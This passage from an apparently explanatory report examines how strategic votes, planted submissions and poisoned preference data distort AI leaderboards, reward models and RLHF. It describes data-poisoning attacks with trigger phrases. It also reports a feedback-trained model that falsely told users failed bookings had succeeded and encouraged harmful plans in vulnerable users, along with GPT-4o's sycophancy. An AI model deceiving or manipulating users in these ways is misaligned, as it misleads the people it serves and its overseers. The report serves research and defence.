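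Some models moved much more easily than others. In a regression by Fleisig and colleagues, the best predictor of a model's gain was the number of rivals up to 50 points above it. On Arena's scale, a model with a 50-point lead should win only about 57% of its comparisons, so a model just below a cluster of rivals can overtake many of them with a modest change in score. Gains in rank therefore overstate the distortion in scores. Rank still matters to companies that advertise it, but a reward model is trained on individual votes and never uses the ranks.

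The number of strategic votes an attacker needs to manipulate a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. When the researchers varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, the same percentage of strategic votes produced about the same gain in rank. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. If the pattern holds there, a gain of two or three places would take up to 100,000 strategic votes, and the largest gains might take half a million.

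That is a long extrapolation, since 5 million votes is about 50 times the 100,000 real votes in the original dataset. The team also created the larger datasets by drawing some of these votes more than once. The near-linear result is more convincing for Arena's specialised leaderboards, such as those for code and search, which have about as many votes as the original dataset.

Both papers report simulations on past data. Neither team cast manipulated votes on the live leaderboard, where the operator can look for and respond to suspicious activity. Fleisig and colleagues' main results also assume the attacker can tell which models are answering. The rank gains therefore show how vulnerable the scoring method is, but a real campaign might achieve less.

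### Commercial stakes and real cases

LMArena (2026), since renamed Arena, announced in a January press release that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It had begun selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses in September 2025, and by December its annualized sales exceeded $30 million. It reported over 5 million monthly users. In October, UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, put annualized sales at $100 million as of June.

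These figures measure the value of the company that runs the leaderboard, not what a higher rank is worth to a model's developer, which would be a better guide to how much someone might spend on a campaign. Fleisig and colleagues argue that rankings affect a developer's revenue by influencing publicity, funding and which models people choose.

Arena's customers include some of the companies whose models it ranks. LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that use its evaluations to improve their models. Strategic votes could therefore affect how developers build models, even if nobody trains a reward model on those votes. Arena has a strong reason to keep voting honest, since it sells analyses based on the votes.

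The Pacific state of Kiribati uses the Borda count for some of its elections. Fleisig and colleagues cite the political scientist Benjamin Reilly, who documented organised strategic voting there and found that it worked. Neighbouring Nauru uses a variant that gives much less weight to lower places on the ballot, and the same tactics seem to have been far less effective there.

Voters in Kiribati exploited the rule when the result mattered to them, but they knew who the candidates were, whereas an arena hides the models' names. The evidence on arenas comes from simulations, which show what a campaign could achieve but not whether anyone has run one. Min and colleagues warned Arena about the threat in September 2024, before publishing their results.

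### Users who steer their own recommendations

People can also vote strategically without wanting to influence anyone else. On a platform that personalises its content, a click or a like affects what the user sees next, so users may click with that in mind. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, modelled this as a repeated game. The platform first commits to an algorithm. In each round it recommends something, observes the user's response and updates its estimate of what the user likes. A naive user clicks on whatever looks enjoyable at the time. A strategic user anticipates the estimate the platform will eventually reach, and clicks in a way that leads to better recommendations in the long run.

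In the paper's example, a film site can classify users only as liking horror, comedy or both. One user enjoys 90% of the horror films and 20% of the comedies.

1. If this user clicks on every film they like, the site concludes that they like both kinds and recommends equal numbers of each. The user then enjoys 55 of every 100 recommendations.
2. If the user ignores all comedies, including the good ones, the site concludes that they only like horror. It makes 99% of its recommendations horror films, and the user enjoys about 89 in 100.

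The site benefits too, because it earns money from clicks and now gets 89 instead of 55. More generally, Cen and colleagues proved that strategic behaviour helps a platform when its interests are close enough to the user's and the algorithm stays the same.

Problems arise when the platform uses the data for another purpose. Suppose the site wants to recommend fewer horror films because some are too violent. Its records indicate that this user never clicks on comedies, although they enjoy one in five. The paper proves that a site in this position may expect a change to reduce clicks when it would actually increase them. The prediction can be badly wrong even if the new algorithm is almost the same as the old one and the site can represent nearly any kind of user.

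Training a reward model on such clicks would similarly change their purpose, because the developer would be treating responses that people gave to steer one product as judgements of quality. In the film example, the reward model would learn to give low scores even to the comedies this user enjoys.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave this way in a follow-up experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They built a music player and recruited 750 participants. They told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the researchers were studying people's musical tastes. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm worked. The descriptions had no effect on which songs the player chose, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what participants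 believed.

Participants who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes clicked these buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. Participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently from the others on almost every measure. The researchers argue that participants were not simply doing what they thought was expected of them.

The 1.9 figure does not measure false votes, since people who believe that likes count may simply record more of their honest opinions. The follow-up survey is more direct evidence of misreporting, though it relies on self-reports. Nearly half of the participants reported behaving strategically on real platforms, and some said they ignored things they liked to avoid getting too much of the same.

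Ratings in chat products may have the same problem. A user who expects the product to learn from feedback might give a thumbs-down to a correct answer because they want shorter ones in future. The rating helps personalise that user's own chatbot, but a reward model shared by all users would learn that the answer was bad. Switching to a less obvious signal, such as reading time, would help only until users found out about it. In the music experiment, the description of the algorithm also affected how much participants' listening times varied from song to song.

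## Strategic submissions

Contributors can also shift a dataset by choosing what people vote on, even if every vote is sincere. Visitors to an arena write the prompts, and AI companies decide which models to enter. Forum members decide which answers to write and which to delete. Checks for dishonest voting will not detect the effects of these choices.

### Prompts that suit one model

Suppose model A wins 40% of votes against model B on English prompts and 80% on Hungarian ones. With 950 votes on English prompts and 50 on Hungarian ones, A wins 42% overall. If A's supporters then submit 267 more Hungarian prompts and vote for whichever answer they prefer, Hungarian prompts make up a quarter of the votes and A's overall share rises to 50%. Unlike strategic voters, these supporters don't need to recognise A's answers.

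Fleisig and colleagues simulated such campaigns on the Arena votes they had used to study strategic voting. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of existing votes in that language. The largest gain was 15 places. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with added Hungarian votes, and a small Llama model rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. As few as 500 added votes could change a model's rank.

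Some of these gains probably come from luck. The simulation required only 20 existing votes in a language, so it could copy each vote up to 500 times, including any lucky wins. In a real campaign, new prompts would bring new votes, and some of the luck would average out. The study's regression supports this explanation, since models gained more when their best language had fewer votes. However, models also gained up to 14 places when the simulation grouped prompts by whether they involved complexity, creativity, domain knowledge or mathematics. A moderate rise in mathematics questions would be harder for an operator to notice than a sudden surge of prompts in Hungarian.

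Fleisig and colleagues point out that if developers reuse an arena's prompts to test new models, prompts skewed by a campaign to promote one model will also make those tests favour similar models. They did not measure this effect. Arena's AutoEval system could be exposed to it because it draws its prompts from recent votes on the site.

The effect on a reward model is less clear. Wins in Hungarian raise A's overall leaderboard position, but honest votes on Hungarian answers need not change how a reward model scores English ones. The reward model might still learn to treat features of A's style as signs of quality in any language. The simulations did not include a reward model, so this is a guess.

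### Copies of a third model

A company can also help its model by entering copies of a different one, because the Borda count averages a model's win rates over all its opponents. Suppose B narrowly beats A, but A does better than B against a weaker model, C:

| Opponents | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each other | 45% | 55% |
| C | 72% | 65% |
| **Average with one C** | **58.5%** | **60%** |
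| **Average with two identical Cs** | **63%** | **61.7%** |

In an arena with models A, B and C, B ranks above A. A has a better record against C than B does, so adding a copy of C counts that advantage twice and moves A above B. The ranking changes even though voters' preferences haven't changed and B still beats A in direct comparisons.

This could not happen with unlimited votes if the Bradley-Terry model described voters exactly. Under that model, whichever of A and B does better against C also wins most of their direct comparisons. Real preferences can differ from this pattern because the models being compared have different strengths and voters have different tastes.

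Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination. For each of the 55 models in their data, they added up to ten copies of whichever model would help it most. One model rose from 19th to 4th, but most gains were between one and seven places. As with the prompts, the simulation copied existing votes, so each copy had the same lucky and unlucky results as the original. An operator can also refuse to list many similar models at once, and reweighting the Bradley-Terry model reduces the largest gains.

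When the researchers combined copies with favourable prompts, one model rose 45 places. That was exceptional, since only nine models rose more than ten.

Ordinary model releases can have a similar effect unintentionally. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and compared the order of the remaining models. Including a family could move an unrelated model by one to four places. Part of this shift came from having fewer votes, since removing the same number of votes at random also changed the order, but for some families the shift was larger than random removal could explain.

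### Copies of a developer's own model

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can gain by entering the same model several times, even when the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model hold exactly. Each copy gets its own random set of votes, so the company has more chances of a lucky high score. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has five of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to about 36%.

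A copy also gives every other model a new opponent, which can help or hurt the company's original entry. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes on each pair. Under those conditions, submitting another copy benefits any company whose model has a realistic but uncertain chance of leading a ranking the company cares about, whether the overall ranking or a narrower one, such as for models with openly available weights.

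To estimate the size of the advantage, the researchers took Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality and simulated new votes. They then counted how many places a model gained when ranked by its best-placed copy. Some models rose seven places or more with a single extra copy. The gains were largest on the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. Models with tightly clustered scores gained most, while the best and worst models gained almost nothing.

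Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each company must rank its own models. The operator calculates the usual scores, then lowers any model's score that exceeds the score of a model its company ranked above it. Suppose two copies of one model score 1,069 and 1,052:

- If the company ranked the luckier copy first, the scores stay as they are and its best is 1,069.
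- If it ranked the other copy first, both copies get 1,052.

In both cases, the company's best score is that of the copy it ranked first. Since the company cannot know which copy will be lucky, it does no better on average than with one entry.

In simulations where companies ranked their models correctly, the average gain from copying fell to about zero, although a few models could still rise by up to two places. The final ranking was also closer to the true one, and stayed closer unless the companies' rankings contained many errors. The researchers acknowledge that a company could still exploit the method by entering copies one after another, looking at each result and placing every new copy at the top of its list until one got a high score.

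### Private variants and Arena's reply

Where a platform allows it, a company can also test several versions of a model anonymously, release the best and keep the other scores secret. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) allege in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let a few favoured companies do this under an unannounced policy. From comparisons they collected on the site between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. More than half of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena, and the paper discloses these entries.

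To see what a company might gain, the team entered one model twice without telling Arena that the entries were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. In a second test, two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Their margins of error also overlapped.

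If these margins are 95% intervals, the random error in a score has a standard deviation of about 11 points. By luck alone, the best of 10 identical copies would then score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 20 about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, although the paper's figures conflict, with one passage giving about 100 points from 10 variants and another about 50 points from 20 variants. Gains of that size require variants that differ in quality.

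If a company privately tests ten variants and releases the one that voters like best, some of its higher score reflects a better model. The company still has an unfair advantage over rivals that cannot run the same test, but the leaderboard correctly shows which released model voters prefer. How much of the score comes from luck depends on which votes Arena counts. Hays and colleagues point out that a company cannot benefit from lucky results in private testing if Arena uses only new votes cast after the release.

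Arena replied that its policy prevents companies from reporting the highest score they got in testing, because it publishes only the score of the model they release. The software developer Simon Willison, who quotes this reply, objected that it avoids the main problem, since a company could still submit dozens of models, choose the one with the highest score and quietly withdraw the rest. It is also unclear from the quoted reply whether votes from the private test count towards the published score.

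According to The Decoder, Arena said that it tries to meet all companies' testing requests within its capacity, and that the paper contains factual errors and misleading statements. It particularly disputed the claim that submitting several variants automatically brings an advantage. Submitting identical variants does bring an advantage if Arena keeps the test votes, but not if it discards them.

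### Who receives the data

Private variants also give companies data, because a company can keep any prompt that an arena sends to its own servers. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to rely on public releases or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving its models. Singh and colleagues estimate from each company's share of the comparisons that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while a group of 83 open-weight models received a combined 29.7%.

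The researchers attribute these differences partly to how often Arena showed each model. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while one from the start-up Reka appeared in at most 3.3%. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely than proprietary ones to disappear in this way.

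Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena return to its published sampling rule, which favours pairs whose results are still uncertain. LMArena says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve visitors' experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. Both sides therefore agree that large companies' models appear more often, but they disagree about whether that is favouritism or a reasonable service to visitors.

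Access to the data can improve a model's results on similar prompts. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of training data and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of a Llama model. The test prompts came from ArenaHard, a set of difficult questions from Arena's visitors:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
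| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena and may reflect overfitting. Repetition in the prompts supports this, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so it is a poor measure of open-ended conversation, and the model may also have learned to give answers that many users find more helpful. Singh and colleagues also trained a language model directly, so their experiment does not measure how the same data would affect a reward model.

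Unequal exposure affects the data available for training reward models. Singh and colleagues estimate that proprietary models accounted for about 61% of the data. A reward model that learned from these votes would therefore be trained on more answers from proprietary models than from open models, unless its developer reweighted the pairs.

### Near-duplicate answers and reward models

Similar submissions can also distort a reward model directly when people choose a favourite from more than two responses. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, traced the problem to the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry formula:

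P(a person chooses response y) = exp(r_y) / sum of exp(r) over all the responses shown

In this formula, adding a third response never changes the odds between the first two. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The property fails when two responses are nearly the same. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline", half should still choose "dog", but the formula with three equal scores predicts that only a third will.

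Xu and colleagues tested what this does to a trained reward model. They used one question, whether the physicist Robert Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. In place of human annotators, they had GPT-4 pick the best answer, with instructions that favoured concise answers 30% of the time and informative ones 70% of the time. They then trained the reward model on two datasets of 800 choices each:

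- When each choice was between one answer from each model, the reward model nearly always gave GPT-4's answer the higher score. It matched about 70% of the choices in the test data.
- When each choice included one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the reward model tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher. It matched fewer than half of the same test choices.

The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both datasets. But when the list had three GPT-4 answers, each got only about 23% of the choices, compared with 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. To fit those shares, the reward model has to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher by ln(30/23.3), or 0.25. It would then predict that GPT-3.5 wins 56% of direct comparisons, when it wins 30%.

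Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert such choices into pairs, though they warn that this may have flaws of its own. The simplest conversion, in which the chosen answer beats each of the others, does not solve the problem. In 100 choices, GPT-3.5's answer would be the favourite 30 times and beat three GPT-4 answers each time, for 90 wins. A GPT-4 answer would beat it in the other 70 choices, so it would again win 56% of its pairs.

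Full rankings can avoid this. If the 70 people who prefer informative answers rank all three above the short one, GPT-4's answers win 210 pairs and GPT-3.5's still wins 90, the correct 30% of the pairs. OpenAssistant asked its volunteers for full rankings, so near-duplicates should do less harm there than on a site that records only a favourite.

The experiment used a single prompt, simulated annotators and a small reward model. It shows that the training formula has a fault, but not how often the fault affects public data. Neither the standard reward-model loss nor DPO has this problem with ordinary pairs. Xu and colleagues found a related failure, even with pairs, in inclusive learning, which uses a language model's own probabilities as scores. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has 10 equivalent wordings, and 40% prefer one that has 100. To match people's choices, the model must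 make each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. It then expresses the more popular idea only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, of the time.

Votes on forums can split in a similar way. Suppose 90 readers like one solution to a programming problem, but three members have posted it with slightly different wording and each version gets 30 upvotes. A different solution with 50 upvotes then beats all three, even after the rounding in Askell and colleagues' formula. Someone who wanted the second solution to win could post rewordings of the first. Readers can upvote all three versions, which would limit the damage. There is no evidence that such a campaign has changed a trained reward model.

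### Answers written for points or by AI

*Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya et al., 2025) argues that sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia produce good data because people contribute out of interest and a sense of belonging. It describes badges and reputation as minor rewards on these sites, and argues that heavier use of outside rewards encourages people to take shortcuts.

Even small rewards can influence what people submit. On Stack Overflow, a writer gets 10 reputation points for each upvote on an answer and 15 if the asker accepts it. A writer who wants points will often do better with several quick answers to popular questions than with one careful answer to an obscure question. Even if readers judge all these answers honestly, a dataset built from their votes will contain few comparisons on hard or unusual problems. Santy and colleagues' position paper does not measure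 this effect.

Language models make it much easier to write answers just to earn points. Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, after members posted large numbers of answers that looked plausible but were often wrong. Data collected after the ban may still contain such answers, because moderators can't reliably recognise them.

Readers may upvote a fluent AI-written forum answer without testing it, which would teach a reward model to score confident mistakes highly. This is plausible, but no experiment on forum data has yet established it. AI authorship alone does not spoil a preference pair, since every response in an arena comes from an AI model.

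### Planted and withdrawn posts

Some marketers post on Reddit in the hope that chatbots will repeat what they write. A chatbot may find a planted post through a web search, or its developer may include the post in pretraining data. Neither requires the post to win votes. To influence a reward model through a dataset like SHP, the post also has to outscore another comment, so the marketer needs either real approval from readers or false votes. Reddit's rules prohibit spam and vote manipulation.

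A planted comment could do harm even if its upvotes were sincere. Suppose a company's employee writes a helpful reply about kitchen knives and recommends the company's own brand. Readers upvote the advice, and the preference pair labels the whole comment, including the recommendation, as better. One such pair would have little influence among hundreds of thousands, but many could teach a reward model to favour the brand. A chatbot repeating a planted claim would not be enough to show that this had happened, because the claim could have come from a search.

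Contributors can also withdraw what they have written. In May 2024, Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI, and some members deleted or overwrote their answers in protest. Moderators restored posts and suspended some of the accounts involved. Deleting an answer doesn't remove it from copies of the site that developers have already downloaded.

A protest in which members delete their answers, like the one at Stack Overflow in 2024, would do the most damage to a preference dataset if the most experienced members took part. Weaker answers to the same questions would then be the highest-scoring ones left, and a developer would label them as preferred. The moderators' response limited this risk at Stack Overflow, and there is no demonstrated effect of the protest on a trained reward model.

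## What distorted votes do to the trained model

Researchers have mostly measured how distorted votes affect leaderboards, where a vote changes only an AI model's score. In training, votes first shape how a reward model scores responses, and those scores then shape what the language model learns to write. A distortion can shrink or grow at either step.

### Why a few votes can shift a rare topic

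A leaderboard gives each AI model one score. Suppose a model has won half of its 8,000 votes, and its supporters add 100 votes in its favour. Its win rate rises from 50% to 50.6%, which adds about four points on Arena's scale, whatever the prompts were about.

A reward model uses the same network weights to compute every score from the text of the prompt and response. A vote changes those weights, which changes the scores of all the prompts and responses that the network treats as similar. The size of the change depends on how many other votes concern similar text.

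Suppose a dataset of 100,000 pairs has 100 in which one answer recommends a particular brand of water filter, and that answer won 30 times. If the manufacturer's staff add 100 votes for such answers, those answers have won 130 of 200 comparisons, or 65%, and the reward model learns to favour the brand. The added votes make up only 0.1% of the data. If the developer tests the reward model on 10,000 other pairs, about ten will mention the brand. Getting all ten wrong would lower its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, well below the test's random error of about 0.5 points.

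Real networks separate subjects less neatly. Honest votes on other household products may keep the brand's score down, or the preference for the brand may spread to questions about kettles. Either way, average accuracy is a poor measure of how the model handles a subject that few test pairs cover.

### What random errors do to a reward model

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested random errors by training reward models on Anthropic's HH data after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs, from none to half. Swapping about 16% of pairs halved the average gap between the two responses' scores for a network with 86 million parameters. For one with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took about 33%.

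If careless voters choose between the two answers at random, half their votes will still match the honest vote. About 33% of votes would therefore have to be careless to swap 16% of the labels, and about 65% to swap 33%.

The score gap and accuracy did not fall together. This fits the formula for careless votes, in which evenly spread errors narrow the score gaps between responses without changing which response scores higher. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss much of the damage.

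Random labels also made the reward model's scores depend more on response length. The correlation between score and length was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 when half the labels were wrong. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about quality, but the model still produces scores, which partly follow length.

### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Reinforcement learning usually limits how far the language model can move from its starting point. A common version maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed. The best solution has a simple form:

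new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

DPO relies on the same relationship.

Suppose 5% of a model's answers flatter the user and are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. If voters prefer the flattering answer 55% of the time, the reward model learns a score gap of 0.20 in its favour. Training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(0.20 / β):

| β | Share of flattering answers after training |
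|---|---|
| No training | 5% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 74% |

A slight preference for flattery among voters can thus lead the model to flatter three times out of four, even though no voter asked for that rate. Careless votes do less harm under this formula because halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, which a developer can largely offset by choosing a smaller β. But changing β cannot remove a bias, because it strengthens or weakens the effect of everything the reward model has learned.

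Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong. They show that the direction of change depends on the covariance, across the starting model's responses, between endorsing the user's belief and receiving a high score. When only a small amount of optimisation has taken place, sycophancy grows if responses that endorse the belief score higher on average than those that don't. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance is

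share of responses with the trait × (1 − share) × difference in average score

A trait that the starting model almost never shows spreads slowly at first, even if the reward model favours it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward model's score, and they derive the smallest such correction that stops sycophancy from increasing.

### Experiments with corrupted preference data

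In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested how much corrupted data it takes to change a language model's behaviour. They added pairs favouring answers that mentioned a chosen company, organisation or group in a positive or negative tone. These pairs amounted to 1% of the Reddit-based SHP data (3,500 pairs) and 4.6% of a subset of HH (2,000 pairs).

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary test pairs | How often the planted kind of answer beats the one people preferred |
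|---|---|---|
| SHP, unaltered | 72.6% | 64.7% |
| SHP with 1% added | 72.7% | 89.8% |
| HH, unaltered | 71.8% | 22.2% |
| HH with 4.6% added | 71.8% | 87.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed, as in the water filter example. The starting figure for SHP may be high because a language model wrote the planted answers, which may have read better than Reddit comments.

The team then trained language models against these reward models using best-of-N. The language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the highest-scoring one, and the language model learned from the picks. An attack counted as successful if the planted kind of mention was becoming more common and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and tone. Positive mentions appeared in at least 95% of the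 top-ranked answers for all six targets on HH and four of six on SHP. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at 3% or less.

Best-of-N selection can quickly make a rare trait common. If 5% of answers have the trait and the reward model always scores those answers highest, the answer selected from 32 will have it with probability 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. In the experiment, every attack succeeded when the starting model already produced the planted mention more than 5.3% of the time.

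The planted answers were also in the data that the language model first learned to imitate, so they affected it through that data as well as through the reward model. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used an uncorrupted reward model to select among answers from the early rounds, few of the selected answers contained the planted mention. They suggest training the reward model on data from a different source than the imitation data, which would add a safeguard beyond cleaning the data.

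An ordinary voter has less power than these researchers had. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) distinguishes adding whole pairs from the more restrictive attack of changing only the labels of existing pairs. Arena visitors do not write the answers they vote on. A forum member can write an answer, but it still has to win votes. Adding the equivalent of 3,500 pairs to SHP would take a large campaign.

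In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested more language models. They altered 3% of the HH pairs so that models would mention a company or political topic whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Most of the 22 models learned the association to some extent. Averaged over four targets, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. When the phrase was absent, most models behaved almost as if they had been trained on clean data. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others.

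The effect grew steeply with the share of altered pairs. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one company, the curve fitted by Fu and colleagues gives a mention rate of about 0.3% with 1% of the data altered, 4.5% with 3%, and 79% with 5%. The curve suggests that altering 1% would have done very little to this model, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of corrupted data can substantially change a model.

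A training method meant for noisy labels gave hardly any protection. In a test where altered pairs made one model less helpful or less harmless, the relevant score fell by an average of 28.6 points with this method and 30.0 with ordinary DPO. Such methods are designed for errors that partly cancel out, but the errors in this data were systematic. The main experiments in *PoisonBench* also used DPO, so they measured language models, not separate reward models.

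A model can learn a corrupted preference without fully acting on it. When models were trained with DPO on HH data with 10% of the pairs altered, their answers to new prompts only partly reflected the corrupted preference (*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, 2026). One explanation the researchers offer is that DPO trains a model to rank one response above another, which does not directly make it likely to write the preferred one.

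*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that ratings from ordinary users can make lasting changes to a model's behaviour for everyone. The experiments used simulated feedback and language models with 7 billion parameters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of distorted feedback in a real product involved no known attack. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

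The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company considers the ratings generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

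In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users rate an answer when they read it, before they find out whether the advice was good.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop it:

- Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
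- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

Another weakness of the user trial is that it could confirm the bias toward agreement instead of revealing it. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses, and usage patterns. If people reward agreement during training, they will probably reward it in the trial as well.

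OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing, let some users try models early, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of models trained with and without the user ratings. The ratings were one probable cause among several, and their share of the effect is unknown. The episode is still the clearest public example of honest feedback contributing to a result the developer did not want.

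### Training a model to please its users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a developer relies more heavily on such ratings. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by another language model. They used KTO, a training method that learns from ratings of single responses and needs no preference pairs. They repeated the cycle of conversations, ratings and training until the simulated users' satisfaction stopped rising.

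The model learned harmful behaviour within a few cycles. In one setting, the model tried to book trips for users, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see the tool, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users wanted support for harmful plans, and the model learned to encourage those plans.

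This can happen even when only some users reward bad answers. In the therapy setting, the researchers made some users easy to manipulate and said so in those users' background descriptions. Even when such users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only in their conversations. A random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of these users. As in the water filter example, averaging over all conversations hides the problem because the model behaves well in the rest.

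Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could make it look safer than it was. Using language models to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and real people may not reveal their vulnerability so clearly. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They argue that the results matter if even a small fraction of real users reward harmful answers. The study had no separate reward model, so its results show the effect of the ratings themselves.

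Experience with a live product supports part of this concern. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a team that trained models to predict whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. In a small study, these predictions agreed well with the team's ordinary reward model on which language models were better. After an experiment with one version failed, however, the team decided against using them directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

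- Users often left useful clarifying questions unrated and gave the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups tended to come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor could guess the rating from the type of request without judging the answer.
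- The predictor gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The team still uses the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses. Its experience illustrates that a signal good enough for comparing language models can be unsafe to optimise, because reinforcement learning changes a model to suit the signal and comparing finished models does not.

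### Testing a reward model by what it trains

The most direct way to judge a reward model is to train a language model with it and ask people about the result. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did this with nine reward models and used the results to develop a cheaper test, Preference Proxy Evaluations. The experiment had four steps:

1. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of which came from Chatbot Arena.
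2. Each reward model scored the answers. The researchers paired its favourite with a lower-scoring answer chosen at random.
3. They used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs.
4. They entered the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes in September 2024.

The original model scored 1,178, the best copy 1,216 and the worst 1,172. Four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement. The largest of them, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring copy.

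Frick and colleagues then looked for tests of a reward model that could have predicted these results. The best was accuracy on single arena votes, whose correlation with the final arena scores reached 0.77. This accuracy is how often the reward model gave the higher score to the answer a visitor had preferred. How well a reward model ranked whole AI models predicted almost nothing about the final scores. Arena's report that its AutoEval system closely reproduces the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that its reward model would be good to train on.

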